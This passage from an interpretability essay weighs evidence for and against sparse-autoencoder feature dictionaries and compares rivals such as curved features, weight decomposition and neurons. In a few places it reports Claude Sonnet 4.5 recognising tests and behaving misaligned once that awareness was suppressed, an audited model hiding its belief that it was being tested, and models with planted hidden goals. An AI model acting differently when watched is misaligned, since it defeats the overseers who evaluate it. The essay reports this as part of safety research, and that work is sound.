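Removing some of the stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. Longer training did not make every entry stable, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

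When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, few dictionary entries recurred from run to run, although the descriptions could still score well. A high description score therefore doesn't show that an entry reflects something the network learned. But much of what recurs across runs on a trained network must come from what it learned, which is some of the best evidence in favour of dictionaries.

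The stable entries may still be wrong. The runs differed only in their starting values and all used the same objective, so a bias such as absorption could recur in every run, just as both Pioneer spacecraft showed an extra acceleration. Makelov and colleagues' unexplained word-order latents were also more similar across runs than expected by chance.

Conversely, an unstable entry can reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same subspace, a flat region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. In their artificial example, 80 features were spread through 32 dimensions and 20 more were crowded into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently.

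The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the example. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable entries were spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the shared subspace is not small. They also say they have not shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

### What did the repairs fix?

Researchers have responded to these problems with new designs. As with length contraction, we can ask whether each design had consequences beyond fixing the problem that prompted it.

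| Repair | Failure that prompted it | What else should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gated and JumpReLU units | strengths come out too small | better reconstruction with equally few latents |
| Matryoshka training | splitting and absorption | closer agreement between runs |
| Transcoders | SAEs describe activations, not computation | latents that predict one another and the output |
| Crosscoders | separate copies of a feature in each layer | fewer latents and shorter explanations |

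Gated and JumpReLU units deal with shrinkage. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and penalizes only the first. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each latent. It leaves values above θ unchanged, sets the rest to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strengths.

As expected, JumpReLU explained more of the variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE with about as many active latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2. It was also more stable than TopK, although nobody had designed it for stability.

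| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

But this repair, like reconnecting OPERA's cable, corrects an error the method introduced, and its success is little evidence that the directions are right. It may even make absorption worse, because on the word "short", absorption cuts a penalty on strengths by 29% but halves a penalty on the number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in JumpReLU dictionaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also shows that JumpReLU keeps the older ReLU design's assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. Both designs can miss concepts that no flat boundary separates.

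*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a training method that addresses absorption by nesting groups of dictionary entries like Russian dolls. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the example of "short", suppose the first group contains only the entry a. In the correct dictionary, this group reconstructs a and misses b, a squared error of 1. In the absorbing dictionary, its only latent is switched off, so it misses both, an error of 2. If the first group's reconstruction and the full dictionary's count equally, absorption adds 1 to the loss and saves 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds 1.7. Matryoshka training therefore removes the incentive for absorption over nearly the whole useful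 range of λ, because at λ = 2 the penalty would switch off even a lone feature of strength 1.

Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. Nesting should also make different runs produce more similar dictionaries, since it leaves fewer equally good ways to arrange the entries. Results from two related designs support this. HierarchicalTopK, which is trained to reconstruct well with several different numbers of active latents, had 72% stable entries, compared with 52% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' SAE, which has an ordered list of entries and produced more consistent features.

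Matryoshka does less well in tests with known features. It was among the designs that found only 7 to 9% of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features, though those features were independent, so there was no absorption to prevent. But it also came last of four designs on a benchmark with correlated features. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest dictionary entry was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment, and Matryoshka might do better with other settings. For now, the evidence that it reduces absorption is stronger than the evidence that it finds the right features overall.

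Transcoders address the criticism that an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly without showing how the network produced it. A transcoder's latents should predict later latents and the model's answers, and researchers can check this by intervening. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder passed this check only partly, because its predictions often differed from the original model's.

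*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder latents are also easier to describe than SAE latents. This is weak evidence that transcoders come closer to the network's own units, since nearly frozen SAEs score almost as well as trained ones on such measures. Korznikov and colleagues say their controls would work for transcoders too, but they have not run them on transcoders.

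A crosscoder reconstructs several layers together from one list of latents, so a feature that persists across layers needs only one entry. This should shorten explanations, as it did in the cross-layer transcoder, which combines a crosscoder with a transcoder. But that transcoder's account of Copenhagen and Denmark is missing steps, which suggests that sharing latents across layers can shorten explanations too much.

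None of these repairs is strictly ad hoc, because each had further consequences that researchers could test. But better reconstruction from JumpReLU confirms only that shrinkage was a fault of the older SAEs. Transcoders and crosscoders rest on claims about the network's computation, so their partial successes and failures are better evidence about whether dictionaries describe it.

The repairs have not yet produced one dictionary that is better overall. ReLU gives the most stable entries but the worst fit. TopK fits better and recovered the most artificial features, but its entries are the least stable. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided part of this trade-off by collecting entries from many runs, choosing those that recurred most often, and briefly training a new dictionary that started from them. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained about as much variance. During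 training, though, some entries drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that the objective itself favours those directions.

### Units made of several latents

Many researchers no longer claim that a dictionary lists a network's true features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing its size to suit the task. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. These positions are reasonable, but they defend dictionaries as useful and give up the claim that dictionaries show what networks are made of.

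A more ambitious defence is that the network's units correspond to groups of latents. Suppose each latent activates for either name in a particular pair, and every name belongs to two pairs. Two active latents then identify a name together, although neither does alone. Makelov and colleagues thought their SAEs had learned something close to this, with latents for small, overlapping sets of names.

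Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label latents and intervene on them one at a time, which makes sense only if individual latents are meaningful. They add that trained dictionaries beat the best random control only modestly, even when a probe can use five latents. The first is a good objection to much current practice. The second is weaker, because a group may need more than five latents and because the nearly frozen dictionary fell well behind on that test.

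Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this defence for the unstable part of a dictionary. If different runs recover the same subspace but divide it differently, the subspace is a better candidate for the network's unit than any single entry. The dictionary would then give one of many possible sets of coordinates for the subspace, and the assumption that each feature has a single direction would be false for that part of the network.

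## Do rival accounts of neural networks explain more?

Researchers have proposed three alternatives to dictionary entries as a network's units: curved features, components of the network's weights, and the individual neurons that dictionaries were meant to replace. Each avoids some of the dictionaries' failures, but so far none does everything that dictionaries do.

### Curved features

Representing a feature as one direction with a strength works well for "this text is in French". It works less well for the days of the week, because Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. In a separate 2024 study, Engels and colleagues examined groups of SAE latents that tend to be active together and found that the days lie in order around a circle in activation space, as do the months. When a model had to work out which day comes two days after Monday, moving its activation to another day's position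 on the circle changed its answer to match.

In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The counts lie along the curve, which winds through about six dimensions. The winding keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart in a small space, while a straight line would have to be very long to do the same. Attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, rotate this curve so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line's width when the line is nearly full.

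A dictionary can still represent a curve, but only by using several latents. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on artificial spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. The company's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes the three patterns they found. In "shattering", each latent covers one spot. In "compact capture", a few shared latents act as coordinates for the whole shape. "Dilution" is in between, with latents that cover larger, overlapping regions.

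The circle shows why training may favour shattering. Four entries that point along the positive and negative axes reproduce every point of the circle exactly, but usually two of them have to be active. Alternatively, n entries spaced evenly around the circle can each cover their own arc. If only the nearest one is active, the average share of squared length missed is

1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ 3.3/n²

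| Entries | Active at once | Average share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as coordinates | 2 | 0 |
| 8, one per arc | 1 | 5.0% |
| 16, one per arc | 1 | 1.3% |
| 32, one per arc | 1 | 0.3% |

Shattering the circle into arcs halves the number of active latents, so a sparsity penalty favors it once the dictionary has enough entries to make the error small. Each doubling of the entries also cuts the remaining error by about three quarters, so splitting further always improves a larger dictionary's fit. Different runs can divide the circle at different points because all arcs are equivalent. Curved features would therefore account for both splitting and the unstable entries that share a subspace.

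Goodfire reports dilution in real language models. For temperature, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat at the opposite end of the surface. The researchers clustered latents by when they were active and recovered several such surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying them in advance. This keeps most of what dictionaries achieved, since a latent's label can be accurate for its own region. It also repairs dictionaries more than it replaces them, because it starts with a trained SAE. Goodfire considers this inefficient and is working on methods to find the surfaces directly.

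Curves are unlikely to explain the whole residual. Shattering a surface with D dimensions gives an error that falls roughly as n^(−2/D), or n^(−2) for a simple curve. In the fits to real dictionaries, the part of the error that shrinks falls only as about n^(−0.3). Surfaces with six or seven dimensions could produce this rate, but so could a long list of rare, ordinary features.

Defenders of one-dimensional features can also reply that correlated features produce circles. Suppose that each day has its own direction, d₁ to d₇, all at right angles, and that text about one day also activates the days before and after at half strength:

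hⱼ = dⱼ + ½dⱼ₋₁ + ½dⱼ₊₁

Researchers often look for shapes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Here it finds a plane that contains 81% of the variation between days, and in that plane the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle. The example has no curved feature, so finding a circle is weak evidence for one. Even if moving a point around the circle changes the answer, that does not prove there is a curved feature, because the move also changes the seven separate strengths.

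Showing that later parts of the network use the position on the curve would be better evidence. The counting study provides some evidence of this, because the attention heads rotate the whole curve. The evidence for the weekday circle is weaker.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the resulting components. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Researchers hope this will prevent feature splitting and give "feature" a clearer meaning, as something the network's mechanisms use.

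Another argument for starting with the weights is that two parts of a network may use the same activation differently. One might respond to a particular country, while another responds to its continent and wealth. If the direction for "Japan" is itself a sum of such attributes, a dictionary that lists both Japan and the attributes at full strength counts the activation twice. A sum of entries therefore can't reproduce the activation while giving every feature its true strength, but the weights could still show both uses.

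Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They wrote each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activation extends along v and writes a proportional amount along u. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

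1. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.
3. Training penalizes changes in the model's output, both for random values of m and for values that an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
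4. Further penalties favour decompositions in which few subcomponents are important on each token and each is important only rarely.

The second and third steps discourage splitting. Suppose the network copies everything in a certain plane, and a decomposition replaces this with ten subcomponents that each copy only what lies along one of ten evenly spaced directions. For an input along one of these directions, the matching subcomponent alone gives the right output, so the other nine seem unnecessary. But the optimizer may switch those nine on, and all ten together make the output five times as large as it should be.

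Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents eightfold. The number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is the method's best result, because the prediction that extra subcomponents would go unused could easily have been wrong. They also decomposed attention, which has been difficult for SAEs and transcoders, and found that most of its subcomponents were spread across several heads.

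The decomposition reproduces the model less well when fewer subcomponents are on:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| important ones, and the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| important ones only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the last column, 27% means the result predicts only as well as the original model did after 27% of its training. An average of 205 subcomponents per token therefore captures the basic behaviour but loses much of what the model learned later. The GPT-4 SAE, which matched a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, is only loosely comparable because it replaced one layer of a far larger model.

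Bushnaq and colleagues also show that a small circuit can mislead. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. It had two tidy pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. But when an optimizer could switch the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents held it at 0.443 under the same attack. The smaller circuit had left out the parts that suppress other predictions.

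Circuits built from SAE latents or neurons could fail in the same way, so this test is stricter than most tests of dictionaries. The whole decomposition passes only a mild version of it. The attack changes the output moderately after 20 optimization steps, but after 160 steps the result has little to do with the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be undesirable, though they do not claim to have reached the right level.

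The method matched the model's output better than transcoders did when few parts were active, but the advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained for the same objective. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, and some still had two unrelated functions, one for positive activations and one for negative.

Scale is the larger weakness. The method decomposed 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, while dictionaries exist for some of the largest commercial models. The researchers think the approach is now roughly ready for larger models. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the method looks for components that matter on only a few tokens, whereas the reasoning behind deception might be active on many. The objection has some merit because the method's penalties discourage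 components that matter on many tokens, but it can still find them. The "princess" circuit contains one that is important on almost every token.

### Neurons after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had turned away from neurons because of a mistake he had helped make. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a neuron for cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron's output seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, so the two researchers concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, says that nothing reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

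He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by small, sensible steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs had nothing in common.

When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that such figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

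Interpretable neurons do not by themselves rule out superposition, and researchers have cited architectural changes that produce more of them as evidence both for and against it. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier work, describes another such change. The researchers took the result as moderate evidence for superposition, because the change may also have made some other features harder to see.

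Cammarata's experiment with network size is more informative. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. He trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. The result would be even more convincing if people who did not know the hypothesis had judged the neurons.

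Older networks can be less readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture matters, but it also means neurons are not a good basis for explaining every network.

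### Testing neurons in language models

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed Cammarata's essay with a study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They examined whether a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

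| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each token | loss rises by 2.9% |
| Use a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description | recovers 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens |

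To identify a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which parts of the network drive each strong activation and which parts use it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Similar connections are a better criterion than similar activating texts, since a neuron may play the same role in two unrelated texts. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

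A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, a 4.8% rise, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to cutting training compute by nearly three quarters. The equivalent loss of compute differs between models, but weak activations clearly contain something that an account based on strong activations leaves out, and so are in effect that account's residual.

The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about, for example, Colorado. SAEs with nearly frozen random directions did well on a similar test. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, which requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token, or the writing test, which requires knowing what the neuron responds to most.

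inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share but a greater number:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
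| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

That averages about 4,600 neurons in each of the larger model's 62 layers, so switching off weak neurons still leaves far too many to read one by one. A dictionary typically uses around 60 latents per layer, though it usually does more damage to the model's predictions.

inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert, which is always on and which they had left untouched. Counting it raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method gave almost the same selectivity. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model in the original study, where routing depends less on which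 token it is.

Marks and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE latents, which partly supported one of the main practical arguments for dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakens that argument. It reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and uses them to trace circuits, so a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons than the earlier work suggested.

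It is also unclear how well the descriptions work on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safeguards. Researchers most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail in those cases.

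### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines neurons by their outputs. A neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. (This "residual" is unrelated to a dictionary's error.) One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. The connection, which isn't obvious from the inputs, is that the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle.

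A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The vectors also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so information spread over many neurons can still be readable.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens, which suits neurons that promote words such as "John" but could miss a contribution that has no corresponding word. The 1% figure also concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron that helped with two unrelated tasks on different occasions could still pass this test.

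The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results matter for the comparison with dictionaries because neurons need no training beyond the model's own.

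### How the rivals compare

| | Curved features | Weight components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the dictionaries' successes? | yes, latents become local regions | partly, and only in a small model | largely for steering, less so for detection |
| Accounts for their failures? | splitting and unstable entries | splitting | avoids errors of fitting, since there is no dictionary to fit |
| Predicts something new? | groups of latents that form surfaces | extra capacity stays unused | text that activates a neuron unusually strongly |
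| Main threat to the evidence | correlated features look the same | stronger attacks break the decomposition | the router, or easy comparisons, may flatter neurons |

Neurons have no reconstruction error simply because they are the network's own variables. That does not make them the best units for an explanation, just as listing the position of every molecule does not explain the weather. The relevant evidence for neurons is that descriptions of them predict their activations and that small sets of them control the network's behaviour. Running the same tests on a network with random weights would show how much of this success comes from the structure of text, as it did for SAEs.

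Goodfire's researchers have worked on all three alternatives, which may be compatible because they describe different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in the part of each layer called the MLP. This is because the residual stream has to carry many features at once, but overlap among the neurons as well would add too much interference. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that gives this view some support. It shows that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

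On this view, a dictionary or a set of curves could describe the contents of the residual stream well, while neurons or weight components describe how the network produces them. Linsefors also cites the parameter decomposition result, in which she took part, where the MLPs had fewer subcomponents in use than neurons. That evidence is weaker because some subcomponents combined two unrelated jobs, and separating those would raise the count.

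## When should feature dictionaries be abandoned, and for which purposes?

Abandoning feature dictionaries could mean no longer believing that their entries are the network's own units, no longer investing in better dictionaries, or no longer using the existing ones. Researchers can do one of these without the others. Physicists no longer believe that Newton's law of gravity is exact, but they still use it for most orbits. We already have enough evidence to drop the strong form of the belief about dictionaries, and to stop using them for some purposes. Whether to keep investing in them is harder to judge.

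### Concepts that people can name in advance

Much of the case against dictionaries comes from tasks that involve detecting or acting on a concept somebody has already named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two large evaluations of this kind. In one, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of an SAE for the same model. Using the latents gave no improvement over using the activations, even when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong or one answer was much more common than the other.

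Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, in a benchmark called AxBench. Four other methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. AxBench also tests steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. For example, a model might have to suggest somewhere to visit, fluently and relevantly, while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues steered with the SAE by turning up the latent that best predicted the concept. Putting the request in the prompt and training the model further on suitable answers both worked better.

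Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks. This explains why they did not win when labels were plentiful. When labels are scarce, though, a good dictionary should help. Suppose that one of 16,384 latents marks the concept exactly, and that each of the others agrees with any given label half the time. After n labelled examples, the number of wrong latents that still fit all of them is on average

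16,384 / 2ⁿ

which is 0.016 for n = 20. Twenty examples would almost always be enough to find the right latent, while a classifier on the raw activation has thousands of weights to set. So unless the ordinary classifiers were already close to their best possible scores, the result suggests that dictionaries mostly did not contain these concepts as single, clean entries.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, tested a related prediction. If latents track what a network represents, a classifier that uses only a few of them should depend less on coincidental patterns in its training examples and work better on unfamiliar text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, reports that this mostly did not happen. Attempts to use SAEs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) also went badly. The classifier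 result is stronger evidence against the dictionary entries than a large residual is, because the team made the prediction in advance and had hoped it was true.

DeepMind's team notes that SAEs also did not beat a simple steering vector on a practical safety problem, although researchers had hoped that dictionaries would supply cleaner directions. Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

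AxBench's steering result is weaker evidence than its detection result because of how Wu and colleagues picked the latents. Turning up latent i by an amount α adds αdᵢ to the activation, where dᵢ is its dictionary direction. For a small change, the score of an output word then changes by about

α (r · dᵢ)

where r measures how strongly that score responds to the activation. How well a latent detects a concept depends on when the encoder switches it on, and r plays no part in that. A latent could therefore be an excellent detector of the bridge and hardly affect whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May reports early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. Choosing latents by those connections should narrow the gap, although a prompt is still easier whenever people can say what they want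 in words.

The SHIFT experiment by Sam Marks and colleagues shows how a dictionary can help even with a known concept. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it learned to rely on gender. A gender classifier trained on the same data would have had the same flaw, because no label separated gender from profession. Marks and colleagues instead looked at which SAE latents the profession classifier used, judged which were about gender, and switched those off. The classifier then did much better on female professors and male nurses. Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether the concept is known, but SHIFT suggests that it matters more whether anyone has examples that isolate the concept.

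### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that researchers have not specified in advance. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know which concepts predict how much attention a news headline gets. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of whole texts and selected latents that predicted attention. These included latents for protest, direct requests and economic inequality. An ordinary classifier could not have proposed these concepts, because someone has to choose its labels first.

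With so many latents, some will seem to predict attention by chance, so researchers have to check candidates on new headlines. Even a latent that passes is not evidence about a network's units, because it only has to describe the texts to pass.

DeepMind's team credits SAEs with several discoveries about language models, including that the models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. SAEs also helped researchers find a goal that colleagues had trained into a model without telling them what it was. Because the colleagues knew the goal, they could score the attempt without first deciding what counts as a true feature.

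Dictionaries now have competition here too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. AI agents given such descriptions also outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods.

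A model's own neurons are another alternative to feature dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap used them to examine models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Beliefs, goals and budgets

In 2024 a member of DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two claims about features. The weak claim, which many experiments support, is that networks represent some things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that such directions describe everything a network does, and that each has a single meaning people can understand. If the strong hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and someone could check a model for safety by going through the list.

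A feature dictionary that fits well may still not show the parts a network uses. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary may instead learn an entry for each of the nine combinations, because each coloured shape then needs only one active entry instead of two. This dictionary fits just as well, but it hides how the network combines colour and shape. A network could also use internal quantities that match nothing in its input or output, like the counter that tracks repetitions in a computer program.

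A network may even work out things it has no entry for. A chess program that searches many moves ahead can choose the better of two moves even though no part of it represents which is better until the search ends. This example shows only that this is possible, because much of the search happens outside the program's neural network. The DeepMind researcher later thought that the original criticism had been too cautious and that the strong hypothesis was simply wrong.

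Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings, was in crisis in Kuhn's sense. In his account, polysemantic neurons put an earlier wave of research into crisis, which superposition and dictionaries resolved. Anomalies have since built up, including feature splitting, feature absorption, mixed results on practical tasks, and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thought DeepMind's negative results of 2025 had finally brought on the new crisis.

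This seems to describe the mood in the field fairly, but a loss of confidence is weak evidence that an ontology is false, as Clairaut's doubts about Newton's law showed. Sharkey proposes parameter decomposition as a possible successor, but he admits that it is not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it resolves the anomalies. The earlier crisis is also a warning because, if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers ended it by adopting an explanation that was largely wrong.

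The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because it did not think SAEs were useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, though it still calls them a powerful tool for discovery. It regrets measuring progress by how well dictionaries reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, because nobody knew what a particular reconstruction error implied about what an SAE could do. It now wants researchers to validate each project on a "proxy task", a practical test that stands in for the real goal.

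Anthropic announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to decompose networks fully into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the need to investigate misbehaviour by existing models, and the worry that newer ones do more of their thinking without writing it down. Both reasons would apply even if dictionaries had turned out to list a network's true units, so the announcement reflects a change of goals rather than a conclusion about what networks are made of. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing SAEs in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a version based on averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

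### Applying the criteria

Scientists can ask several questions about a theory before they know whether it will hold up, including whether their method could produce the observed pattern by itself. Dictionary methods often could produce patterns such as feature absorption and good description scores by themselves, so neither is strong evidence about whether a network has the kind of features that dictionaries assume.

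Besides reducing the residual, real features should let people detect a concept from a few examples, keep working on unfamiliar text, and change the output when amplified. Dictionaries partly passed tests of steering the output but mostly failed tests of detecting concepts. The detection tests were thorough enough to have revealed a large advantage.

Fitting a dictionary of 16,384 entries to a layer with 2,304 dimensions sets about 38 million numbers for the directions alone. Researchers have plenty of activations to fit, so the number isn't a problem in itself. But the same directions should also work elsewhere, and they do so only partly. About half the entries in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run, and general dictionaries did worse than specialized ones on medical text.

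Sharkey notes that the repairs proposed so far for features spread across layers or attention heads either conflict with one another or leave the other anomalies unsolved. Bohr's theory of the atom showed that a theory can survive such problems. But the sparse dictionary designs all assume that the best description of an activation uses few entries, so that assumption is an obvious possible cause of them.

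A replacement would have to do what dictionaries already do well, such as suggesting concepts nobody had named, helping to expose a planted goal, and removing an unwanted cue as SHIFT did. These are separate tasks, so researchers can replace dictionaries for one purpose at a time.

### What would justify each decision?

| Decision | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop believing | entries that different methods agree on carry little of the network's behaviour | run the network on those entries alone |
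| Stop investing | better dictionaries stop bringing better results | compare successive designs on practical tasks chosen in advance |
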